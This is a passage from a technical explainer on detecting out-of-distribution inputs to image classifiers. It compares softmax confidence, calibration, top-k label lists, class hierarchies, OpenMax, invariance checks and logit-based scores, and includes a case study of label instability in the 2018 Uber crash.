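Li and colleagues argue that many applications should handle mild covariate shifts gracefully instead of detecting them. They also note that designers build networks to keep their predictions stable under such shifts, which makes it harder to use those predictions to detect the shifts. By that standard, the model in the SNLI result may be doing what its users want.

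QNLI is a fairer test. Each example pairs a question with a sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. A question such as "When did the bridge open?" contains no claim that a premise could entail or contradict, so the three labels don't really fit. BART was still confident enough that more than four out of five of these pairs passed the MSP check. This result supports extending the argument about label uncertainty beyond images, though it comes from only one model and one dataset.

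### Images chosen because a network was confident

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O, a test set of 2,000 unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently mislabeled. They chose 200 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution classes and collected candidate images from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, after removing the classes that also belong to the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, and people then selected clear, high-quality examples.

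They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had done for misclassifications. Random flagging would score 16.7%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 test images are OOD.

| Network | Area under the precision-recall curve, MSP |
|---|---|
| Random flagging | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 24.8% |

The ResNet-50 figure means very little by itself. The researchers used a ResNet-50's confidence to choose the images, so a detector that relies on the same kind of confidence was bound to fail. The rows for the other networks are more informative because those networks were not used in the selection. They show that networks trained on the same photographs evidently make many of the same confident mistakes. If those mistakes were accidents of one network's training, another network should have handled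 the images about as well as any other new classes, but even a transformer, which has a very different design, did only modestly better than chance.

ImageNet-O doesn't measure how often out-of-distribution images get high confidence in practice. It contains only the worst cases from a very large collection, whereas users of a food app don't choose their uploads to fool the classifier. A detector could therefore do badly on ImageNet-O and still catch most of the images of new classes that users upload.

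Selecting images by confidence also tends to keep contaminated ones, because a network may be confident about an image that contains an object from a class it was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they inspected. In some cases the class names themselves overlap, as with pickles, which come from the larger collection, and cucumbers, which are an ImageNet class. The original test used only 200 ID classes, so its contamination may be lower, because objects from the other 800 classes still count as new. In tests that treat all 1,000 classes as ID, the full 20.2% counts as contamination.

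### Different confidence from a different random seed

High confidence on a new class may also be partly due to chance. A number called the seed determines the network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with five different seeds and measured how well the MSP separated CIFAR-10 from two sets of OOD images.

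With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the AUROC against photographs of house numbers averaged 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. With some random seeds, the network gave very confident labels to digits that look like none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The average against CIFAR-100 was similar, at 86.1%, but the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. This may be because house numbers look fairly similar, so a network's accidental response to one digit will apply to most of them, while its accidental responses to images from a hundred varied classes tend to cancel out.

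The paper proposes an alternative to cross-entropy, which is an incentive to show cross-entropy's weaknesses, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. But Mukhoti and colleagues saw similar variation in entropy between models trained on the same data. Although training determines how a network responds to cars and frogs, its response to digits remains largely undetermined.

Retraining the same network on the same data can change which unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same. A detection test therefore applies only to the trained copy it was run on. An operator who retrains the classifier every month needs to rerun the OOD tests and choose a new cut-off each time.

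### Calibration as a remedy

Networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies, and temperature scaling corrects this with little computation. Using labelled in-distribution examples held out from training, the developer chooses the temperature at which the network's confidence best agrees with the labels. For an overconfident network, this temperature is above 1 and lowers the confidence of every prediction.

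Raising the temperature also lowers the confidence of correct predictions. In the pizza example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.553 for both the real pizza and the selfie, because their logits differ only by a constant. The lower number may mislead a user less, but it doesn't help a detector tell the two pictures apart.

With two classes, temperature can never change the ranking of inputs, because the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order. With more classes the ranking can change. Consider two invented inputs to a five-label classifier:

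| Input | Logits | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.834 | 0.405 |
| B | 1.5, 0, −4, −4, −4 | 0.809 | 0.479 |

Input A scores higher at temperature 1, but input B scores higher at temperature 3. A higher temperature gives more weight to low-ranked labels, and the classifier assigns almost no probability to three of those labels for B. Raising the temperature therefore improves detection if ID inputs tend to look like B and OOD inputs like A, and worsens it if the reverse is true. The developer picks the temperature to suit ID data, without knowing which is the case, so any gain in OOD detection is a coincidence.

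Experiments with training losses support the same conclusion. Zhan and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 or 2,000 examples and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on in-distribution (ID) images. For each loss, they also reported how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated ID images from images of house numbers, measured by AUROC. The losses included focal loss, which puts less weight on examples that the network already classifies well, and mean absolute error, which penalises the absolute difference between the output and the correct label.

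| Training loss | Calibration error, 5,000 examples | Calibration error, 2,000 examples | AUROC against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.8% | 14.8% | 88% |
| Focal loss | 4.5% | 11.1% | 87% |
| Mean absolute error | 9.2% | 16.0% | 91% |
| Generative cross-entropy (the paper's own) | 6.8% | 10.6% | 94% |

Focal loss gave better calibration than cross-entropy at both sizes but did not improve detection. Mean absolute error gave worse calibration and, if anything, better detection. The AUROC differences between these three losses are small compared with the variation between seeds, and the paper's own loss improved both calibration and detection, so the table doesn't prove that calibration harms detection. But it does show that a developer can't use a good calibration score as evidence of good OOD detection.

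Calibration improves the estimate of which label applies to an in-distribution input, but not the estimate of whether the input is in-distribution.

### The value of an imperfect signal

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* makes the better defence of maximum confidence. It accepts the argument about label uncertainty but holds that a proxy can be useful without measuring exactly the right kind of uncertainty. In published tests, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75% to 99%, well above chance, and modifications designed specifically to capture that kind of uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

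More recent work on larger images partly supports this. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detection methods across many networks, using a new set of 5,879 images that they had individually checked for ImageNet objects. Many of the methods did not consistently improve on the MSP. Li and colleagues, despite their criticism, also describe it as highly competitive. Across 54 ImageNet classifiers, they found that its AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, the results varied more and depended on the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from a collection that developers often use for pretraining, so some of the best scores came from networks that had been pretrained on the supposedly new classes.

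The optimistic and pessimistic figures are compatible because an AUROC of 80% can occur with an FPR95 of 60%, as in the ten-input example at the start. The figures also come from different conditions. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* deliberately used standard datasets with few ambiguous ID inputs and no adversarial ones, whereas Li and colleagues sought out ambiguous photographs and closely related new classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) interprets the evidence as supporting softmax confidence for applications without high risk or strict reliability requirements, which seems about right.

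On ImageNet-OOD, a cut-off on a ResNet-50's maximum confidence that flags 5% of in-distribution images also flags about 23% of images from new classes, between four and five times as many as random flagging would. This gives a food app an easy way to find some of the new dishes that users are photographing, but missing about 77% is unacceptable for a system that must not label a new kind of lesion as benign.

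The misses can also be concentrated in particular classes, which the average doesn't show. The car-and-truck network gave dogs as a class the same confidence as trucks, and the clock in the pizza example would go undetected every time. A new class that shares the right features with a known one can keep receiving confident labels indefinitely. If each OOD image instead had an independent 23% chance of triggering an alarm, a new class that appeared a hundred times would almost certainly be noticed. An operator who can name the new classes that would do the most harm should therefore collect examples of each and check their confidences separately.

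## Reading the top-k label list for one input

A cut-off on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags inputs without indicating what is wrong with each one. The top-k list shows which labels the classifier scored highest, which can help an operator decide whether to ask for another photograph, give a broader label or collect examples of a new class. It doesn't help with inputs that the cut-off fails to flag, such as the wall clock that the classifier labelled a pizza with a score of 0.982.

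### Five checks on a flagged input

Suppose a classifier with ImageNet's 1,000 labels flags two photographs, A and B. The outputs are invented.

| Rank | Probability | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | Siberian husky | Umbrella |
| 2 | 0.28 | Malamute | Accordion |
| 3 | 0.15 | Eskimo dog | Strainer |
| 4 | 0.08 | Norwegian elkhound | Traffic light |
| 5 | 0.05 | Samoyed | Sock |

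The operator can work through five checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Compare the top probability with the values recorded on held-out in-distribution (ID) images. If 3% of those images score below 0.34, the input is unusual but hardly unique.
2. Compute the margin between the first two labels. Here it is 0.06, which is nearly a tie.
3. Add up the list and subtract the total from 1. The result, 0.10, is the probability left for the other 995 labels.
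4. See whether the labels belong to one family of things.
5. Make small changes to the image, such as mirroring it, and see whether the list survives.

The second and third checks can separate inputs that have the same MSP. An image with probabilities of 0.34, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03 has a margin of 0.29 and half of its probability outside the list, so one label is well ahead and hundreds of others have low probabilities. The third check requires k to be well below the number of labels, because a top-5 list for a classifier with five labels always contains all of the probability.

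Lists A and B give identical results on the first three checks. If their other 995 probabilities also match when sorted, entropy and every other score that uses only the sorted probabilities will match too. The lists differ in their label names. About 120 of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, so five labels drawn at random would all be breeds only about once in 43,000 draws. List A therefore suggests that the network detected the features of a northern sled dog but could not distinguish the breed. List B suggests that it detected bits of evidence for several things but no coherent object.

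### Ordinary inputs with strange lists, and the reverse

An ordinary photograph can produce a list like B's. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), show an ImageNet picture of a jeep and an agama, a kind of lizard. Its official label is "agama", but their system gave "jeep" the highest probability, 0.26. When they cropped the picture, the system accepted one part as a jeep and the other as an agama. ImageNet has many such crowded photographs, including the ones that Li and colleagues used to study label uncertainty. Cropping is a sensible next step for an input like B. If separate parts each produce a clear label, the photograph just contains several known things. An odd label can also be correct for something in the background, as with the oranges behind the flying fox.

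The opposite mistake is to trust a list because its labels are closely related. A photograph of a sled dog breed that has no label could easily produce list A, since the breed shares most of its features with the labeled ones.

| | Input from a known class | Input from a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Related labels | A husky that could pass for a malamute | A dog of an unlisted breed |
| Unrelated labels | A table with an umbrella and an accordion on it | A machine unlike anything on the label list |

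Relatedness among the labels therefore doesn't show whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), but it is more useful for choosing a response. "Dog" is correct in both cases in the first row, so an application that can use such a broad label doesn't need to distinguish between them. In the second row, no broad label is useful, so a person has to review the input.

### Measuring relatedness with a class hierarchy

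An operator with thousands of flagged images needs a program to judge whether labels are related. Such a program usually uses a class hierarchy such as WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific. In a simplified tree, the five breeds sit under "dog", which sits under "animal". Each object in list B sits under its own category, such as "musical instrument" or "clothing", and these categories all sit under "man-made object". "Animal" and "man-made object" share one root.

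One measure is the total probability of all the labels under a category. For input A, "dog" gets at least 0.90, and more if some of the remaining 0.10 belongs to other breeds. For input B, "man-made object" also gets at least 0.90. These totals must be interpreted relative to the size of the category, because a classifier that spread its probability evenly over all labels would give "dog" about 0.12 and "man-made object" roughly 0.5. A program should therefore find the narrowest category that reaches a chosen total, say 0.80, and report how broad it is.

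Path distance is the number of edges on the shortest route between two labels in the tree. Two of A's breeds are 2 edges apart, up to "dog" and down again, while two of B's objects are 4 edges apart. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, also used Wu–Palmer similarity, which is twice the depth of the two labels' closest common ancestor divided by the sum of the labels' depths. Counting the root as depth 1, two breeds score 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75 and two of B's objects score 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.50.

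These measures depend on the tree, which groups labels by meaning, so labels that look alike can be far apart. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) points out that "laptop computer" is nine edges from "computer keyboard" in the hierarchy of tieredImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. A classifier shown a close-up of a laptop would split its probability between these two distant labels.

For sound, the label names may not help at all. Shalev and colleagues measured the Wu–Palmer similarity between ordinary classifiers' wrong labels and the correct ones. It averaged 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.26 on spoken commands. A speech recogniser presumably confuses words that sound alike, such as "tree" and "three", which need not be related in meaning.

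### Classifiers that can answer "some kind of dog"

Several researchers have built the hierarchy into the classifier, so that it can stop at a broad category when its confidence in the specific one is low. Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, trained a network with a separate softmax at every branching point. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities along its path. For "husky", this is the probability of "animal", times that of "dog" given an animal, times that of "husky" given a dog. The system finds the most probable label, then follows the path down towards it and stops just above the first node that fails a threshold.

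The tests used classes held out of training. Some were single classes with close relatives among the known classes (fine), and others were whole branches of the class tree (coarse). The table compares the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ordinary network with the highest path probability of the hierarchical network.

| Dataset | Held-out classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, path probability |
|---|---|---|---|
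| ImageNet-100 | 2 fine | 72% | 79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 15 coarse | 93% | 95% |
| ImageNet-1K | 54 fine | 74% | 73% |
| ImageNet-1K | 74 coarse | 80% | 82% |

The seven-point gain in the first row comes from only two held-out classes, and it disappeared on the full dataset, which had 54. A hierarchy does not seem to make close relatives of known classes much easier to detect, but it does let the system assign them to a broader category. On the smaller dataset, the system placed 73% of OOD images in the correct broader category while keeping 74% accuracy on ID images. Most of its mistakes on OOD images were too specific, such as labeling a bird from a new species as a known one. Replacing WordNet with a tree built from the network's own weights made little difference, even though such a tree should follow appearance more closely.

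In ProHOC, Wallin and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each depth of the hierarchy. The idea is that a network trained only to tell dogs from cats will rely on features common to all dogs, which an unlisted breed should share. At each category, ProHOC adds an option for "none of the known kinds". This option has no training examples, so ProHOC computes its weight by adding the probability outside the category to the entropy among the category's known members.

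List A illustrates the calculation if "dog" has only those five breeds beneath it. The probability outside "dog" is 0.10. After rescaling the five breeds to add up to 1, their entropy is 1.41 (with natural logarithms), so "a dog of no known breed" has a weight of 1.51, against 0.90 for the breeds combined. Dividing by the total gives 0.63 for "a dog of no known breed" and 0.14 for "husky". ProHOC then chooses the answer with the smallest expected path distance from the truth. Given that the animal is a dog, that distance is 0.37 edges for "dog" and 1.09 for "husky", so the answer is "dog". A real husky with this list would get the same answer, because the probabilities for ambiguous known animals look like those for new ones.

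The results show how much accuracy the method loses by being cautious. Accuracy is averaged over classes, and an OOD image counts as correct only if the method names its closest known category exactly.

| Dataset | ID, ordinary network | ID, ProHOC | OOD, method of Chen and colleagues | OOD, ProHOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 79.7% | 62.5% | 7.8% | 30.3% |
| Plant and animal species | 72.4% | 57.7% | 8.4% | 35.6% |
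| Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 14.4% | 22.7% |

An ordinary network scores zero on the OOD images because it can only give specific labels. ProHOC named the right category for roughly a quarter to a third of them, but lost 7 to 17 points of ID accuracy. Its wrong answers were often close to the correct category. Its answers on OOD images averaged 1.1 to 1.5 edges from the correct category, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 for an ordinary network. The figures for the older method are far below the 73% in its own paper, probably because most of the classes held out in that paper belonged to large missing branches, for which a very broad answer is correct.

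ProHOC can also place an input at the root, meaning that the input fits nowhere in the tree. Wallin and colleagues tested this with the aircraft classifier on three collections of unrelated images, and ProHOC placed between 78% and 94% of the images at the root. However, allowing placement at the root lowered the average of its ID and OOD accuracy on aircraft from 50.3% to 47.1%.

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can still add up its probabilities within each broader category. In the same paper's tests, where the correct depth in the hierarchy was given for each OOD image, this picked the right category 68.5% of the time on the ImageNet subset and 73.6% on species, slightly below the 70.1% and 76.5% that specially trained networks achieved. The gap was much larger on aircraft, at 50.3% against 67.3%. The top level of the aircraft hierarchy is the manufacturer, and two airliners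 from rival companies can look more alike than two planes from the same one. The paper describes this as a basic limitation of such methods, since a hierarchy can't help place a new class that doesn't look like its relatives.

### Which known labels new classes receive

Reading a list this way assumes that a network gives an unfamiliar object the labels of things the object resembles. Shalev and colleagues recorded examples of this with a model trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on scenes. The percentages they report are shares of images, so they describe single predictions for many images, not the top-k list for one image.

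| Scene | Most frequent labels |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed (56%), couch (18%), wardrobe (8%) |
| Bridge | Bridge (26%), road (13%), sea (9%) |
| Tower | Skyscraper (34%), castle (20%), rocket (6%) |

These labels are related to what the images show. Many are correct, because a bedroom contains a bed and "bridge" is on the label list, so the scenes were never fully out-of-distribution. "Rocket" is an error for a tower, but the two have similar outlines. A list with "skyscraper", "castle" and "rocket" would therefore make sense to anyone who saw the picture, even though the labels would look partly unrelated in WordNet because a rocket isn't a building.

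Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, measured how often a network gives an OOD image the label of its most similar training image. They call this rate nearest category generalization. If a digit classifier is trained without nines and gives 60 of 100 nines the labels of their nearest training images, its score is 60%.

The researchers were mainly interested in adversarially robust networks, which are trained to keep their predictions stable when someone alters an image slightly in the most damaging way. These networks consistently matched the nearest neighbour's label more often than normally trained ones. This held even for images that differed from the training data by much more than the alterations the networks had learned to withstand. The labels a network gives a new class therefore depend on its training as well as on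 the picture, and an operator who switches to a robust network may see different lists for the same unfamiliar objects.

The score also depends on the similarity measure. Two photographs can have similar pixel values because both have a snowy background, regardless of what is in the foreground. A network that labels an input based on such a neighbour will produce labels that are consistent with the pixel values but give the operator no information about the object.

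### OpenMax and the usual company of a label

Inputs from a known class typically share runner-up labels. When Bendale and Boult looked at the logits for pictures of sharks, they saw high values for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low values for dogs and baseballs. Their method, OpenMax, stores this pattern for every class and checks whether a new input fits it. This automates part of the relatedness check without a hierarchy, because the classifier's outputs on training images define which labels belong together.

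The preparation takes two steps.

1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is that class's stored pattern. (The paper says "penultimate layer", but the layer it uses has one value per class and feeds straight into the softmax.)
2. Measure how far each of those training images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. The experiments used the 20 largest.

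For a new input, OpenMax takes the classes with the highest logits, for example the top ten. It measures the input's distance from each class's pattern and uses the Weibull distribution to convert that distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class. It then reduces each of these logits in proportion to that probability, with the largest reductions for the highest-ranked classes. The total amount removed becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown". A softmax over the resulting 1,001 classes gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a cut-off.

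The example below shows how the method might work on A and B, using the top five classes and a highest logit of 10. The outlier probabilities are invented, on the assumption that a husky's usual runners-up are other sled dogs and that an umbrella's usual runners-up do not include accordions.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier probability for each of the five classes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total removed from the five logits | 0.96 | 9.63 |
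| New probability of the first label | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "unknown" | Below 0.001 | 0.51 |

OpenMax now makes opposite decisions on two inputs that no score based on sorted probabilities could separate. Its weakness is that it multiplies the logits, so unlike softmax it depends on their absolute size. If every logit for input B were 10 lower, the first logit would be zero and OpenMax would remove nothing from it.

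Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network with an accuracy of about 57% on ImageNet. The test set had 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 images from 360 classes that the dataset's organisers had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial pictures that look meaningless to people but that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the best cut-off on the softmax probability, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. That total combines results on unseen classes and fooling images, and Bendale and Boult stress the method's success on fooling images, which will appear in few applications.

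OpenMax is weakest on inputs that would produce a list like list A. A new kind of shark produces high logits for known sharks and large fish in nearly the usual pattern, so its logits lie close to the stored average and OpenMax may accept it. Bendale and Boult therefore kept the confidence threshold as a second test. OpenMax also tends to wrongly reject crowded photographs. For example, it rejected the picture of the agama and the jeep as an example of an agama.

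### Does the list survive small changes?

Mirroring a photograph or raising its contrast rarely changes what it shows, so a well-founded label should stay the same. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) compared each image with five altered copies: one mirrored, one slightly blurred, one converted to greyscale, one with contrast increased by a factor of 1.3, and one with brightness adjusted by a power of 0.85. They show two photographs with the same maximum confidence, one classified correctly and one wrongly. The probabilities stay fairly steady across the copies of the correctly classified photograph but fluctuate for the other. The misclassified photograph in another pair can be detected the same way, even though both confidences are close to 1. Checking stability can therefore catch some errors that a cut-off on the MSP would miss, but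 only if the system runs the test on every input, which takes six times the computation.

The flagged photographs A and B might behave like this:

| Version | Input A, first two labels | Input B, first two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Husky 0.34, malamute 0.28 | Umbrella 0.34, accordion 0.28 |
| Mirrored | Malamute 0.33, husky 0.30 | Sock 0.31, umbrella 0.20 |
| Greyscale | Husky 0.36, malamute 0.27 | Strainer 0.29, traffic light 0.21 |

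The top label changes for both inputs. A's top two breeds are only 0.06 apart, so a very small disturbance can swap them, and counting changed labels would exaggerate the problem. A's category stays "dog" throughout. For B, each version gets a different object as its top label, and these objects share no category narrower than "man-made object". It therefore makes sense to check whether the broad category is stable as well as the label.

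Bahat and Shakhnarovich used two more formal tests. One flags the input if the divergence between the probabilities for the original and those for a copy exceeds a threshold. The other takes the highest logits of the original (5, 10 or 20, depending on the dataset), finds the logits of the same classes in every copy, and feeds them all to a small network trained to predict errors. To detect new classes, they hid some known classes from a second classifier and used the hidden classes as stand-ins for new ones.

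The small network received the logits in sorted order, without being told which class each one belonged to, and discarding this information improved results in most cases. This may be partly because a detector needs many examples to learn what each of 1,000 class names implies, whereas a ready-made hierarchy already contains that knowledge. Still, the result suggests that most of the usable signal was in the shape of the list and how it changed, so an operator should test whether adding names helps before relying on them.

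The changes have to suit the task. Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d", and greyscale removes the colour a fruit-grading classifier relies on. Developers also commonly mirror images at random during training, which teaches the network to ignore mirroring even in unfamiliar objects. A stable list can still be wrong, since the clock in the pizza example is just as round and patterned when mirrored.

### A label that kept changing on the road

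Video already contains altered copies of an input, since each frame shows the same object from a slightly different position. The best-documented case of an unstable label in a deployed system is a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car driving itself at night struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the system's record of how it classified her.

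| Seconds before impact | Label |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history. Without that history, it often treated her as stationary, and when it did predict movement, it at first predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second by design, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

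The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, so a rule that treated repeated changes as a warning could have raised an alarm by then. However, the NTSB report doesn't give how often the labels of ordinary objects changed, so we can't use it to estimate how many false alarms such a rule would cause. A coarser label, such as "object to avoid", would also have been more stable because it covers vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects alike. The object's position was available throughout.

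The crash is only partly an example of OOD detection. "Pedestrian" was one of the system's labels, so she did not belong to a new class. The system never gave her that label because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The record also contains only the final labels from radar and laser sensors, without probabilities or runners-up, so it can't show whether low confidence or a strange top-k list would have given an earlier warning.

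Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's estimate covers many changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

### Showing the list to a person

Operators often show a human reviewer the top-k list, hoping that an odd set of labels will stand out. Chen and colleagues similarly expect broad labels to help users make more informed decisions, but their experiments measure only the classifier. The other experiments on label lists described here don't involve reviewers either, so they don't show whether people catch more OOD inputs with a list than with a single label and its confidence.

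Showing reviewers the full list could make them better or worse at catching new classes. List B would probably make a reviewer check the input more carefully, but a list of five sled dogs might convince the same reviewer that the classifier is right, even if the breed is new. An operator can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same mixture of known and new classes, showing the full list to only one group, and counting the new classes each group catches and the known ones it wrongly rejects.

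## Scores computed from the whole output vector

A reviewer can read a top-k list label by label, but an automatic check has to reduce the output to one number and compare it with a cut-off. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is one such number, but other scores use more of the output and often rank the same inputs differently.

In the formulas below, p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities and z₁, z₂, … are the logits, both sorted from largest to smallest, and K is the number of labels. Entropy and similar quantities are larger for more unusual inputs, so a detector negates them to keep the rule that a higher score means the input is more like the training data.

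### Margin, entropy and GEN

The margin, p₁ − p₂, depends only on the two highest probabilities, while entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, depends on the probabilities of all K labels but not on which label has which probability. Two hypothetical outputs from a classifier with 1,000 labels show how far the two scores can disagree.

| Output | MSP | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels at 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
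| One label at 0.5, the other 999 at about 0.0005 each | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.15 |

These outputs have the same MSP. The first is more suspicious by margin because its top two labels are tied, but the second is far more suspicious by entropy because half of its probability is spread over hundreds of labels. An ambiguous in-distribution (ID) photograph tends to produce a tie between two labels, so the margin seems better suited to finding doubtful labels than unfamiliar inputs.

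Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed a generalized entropy that reacts more strongly to small probabilities:

GEN(x) = −Σ pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ, summed over the M most probable labels

GEN uses γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At this γ, a label with probability 0.001 adds 0.50 to the sum, more than half the 0.87 that a label with probability 0.5 adds. In ordinary entropy, a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.007. GEN can therefore detect slight departures from a fully confident prediction.

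This sensitivity is also why GEN leaves out the least likely labels. If each of the bottom 900 labels had a probability of one in a million, together they would have less than 0.1% of the probability but add about 226 to the sum, while the top 100 can never add more than 63. Tiny random differences among irrelevant labels would then determine the ranking of the inputs.

None of these scores distinguishes the pizza from the selfie in the first example, because the classifier assigns both photographs the same probabilities. Only a score that uses the logits can separate them.

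### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Suppose a classifier with three labels produces the logits (10, 5, 5) for one input and (5, 0, 0) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both inputs have an MSP of 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁵), or about 0.987, and the same margin and entropy.

The maximum logit is simply z₁, so it is 10 for the first input and 5 for the second. The energy score combines all the logits:

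energy(x) = log Σ exp(zᵢ)

The energy scores are 10.01 and 5.01, though many papers define energy with the opposite sign. The pizza has a maximum logit of 4.0 and an energy of 4.19, while the selfie has a maximum logit of 0.5 and an energy of 0.69. Either score could therefore flag the selfie where the MSP could not.

Training doesn't directly determine the overall level of the logits, because cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities. The level is informative only because unfamiliar inputs often produce weaker features and therefore smaller logits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found the opposite when they trained small networks on a few MNIST digits and tested them on the handwritten characters of Omniglot.

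| Training images | Accuracy on digits | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 86% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 72% | 59% |

An AUROC of 6% means that a random Omniglot character had a larger maximum logit than a random digit 94% of the time. The maximum logit did worse on Omniglot than on the other three out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. On pictures of clothing, it had a higher AUROC than entropy with 5,000 training images (83% against 79%) but a lower one with 1,000 (61% against 68%). Averaging the logits of 500 networks sampled by a Bayesian method raised the Omniglot AUROC with 500 training images from 6% to 99.9%, although those networks were also more accurate. A developer with little training data should therefore check whether OOD inputs score higher or lower than in-distribution ones before using a logit-based score.

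### Why many similar classes lower confidence

The maximum logit became a standard baseline after Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) found, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, that the MSP has a particular weakness when there are many labels. Many ImageNet classes look alike, and a network splits its probability among them even when the photograph is ordinary. Three invented inputs to a classifier with 1,000 labels show the effect.

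| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known object with no similar labels | 10, then 999 zeros | 0.96 | 10 | 10.04 |
| Husky | 10, four similar breeds at 9, then 995 zeros | 0.40 | 10 | 10.92 |
| Unfamiliar object | 7, then 999 zeros | 0.52 | 7 | 7.65 |

The evidence for "husky" is as strong as the evidence for the known object in the first row, but the four similar breeds reduce the MSP to 0.40. The unfamiliar object has a higher MSP only because no other label on the list resembles its top label. The maximum logit and energy both rank the husky above the unfamiliar object. However, a dog of an unlisted breed that produced the same logits as the husky would get the same scores and also be accepted.

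*Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which the FPR95 of the MSP rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. Similarity between classes probably explains part of the increase, but having more classes also makes the classification itself harder.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, which has 365 classes of scenes. The table shows most of their results on photographs and one kind of synthetic image.

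| Training data | OOD inputs | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 68% | 56% |
| ImageNet | Scenes (Places365) | 64% | 59% |
| ImageNet | Scenes (LSUN) | 66% | 63% |
| ImageNet | Computer-generated blobs | 26% | 32% |
| Places365 | Textures | 86% | 72% |
| Places365 | Computer-generated blobs | 59% | 6% |
| Places365 | New kinds of scene (Places69) | 88% | 89% |

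Using the maximum logit instead of the MSP lowered the average FPR95 across all test sets, including random noise, from 41% to 36% on ImageNet and from 53% to 37% on Places365. But about two-thirds of the Places365 gain came from the blobs, which few deployed classifiers will receive. On new kinds of scene, the most realistic test of the Places365 network, the maximum logit was no better than the MSP.

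The maximum logit loses its advantage over the MSP when there are only ten classes. Hendrycks and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 90.1% for the MSP and 90.2% for the maximum logit on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports nearly equal AUROCs on CIFAR-10, but an FPR95 of 48% for the maximum logit and 37% for the MSP.

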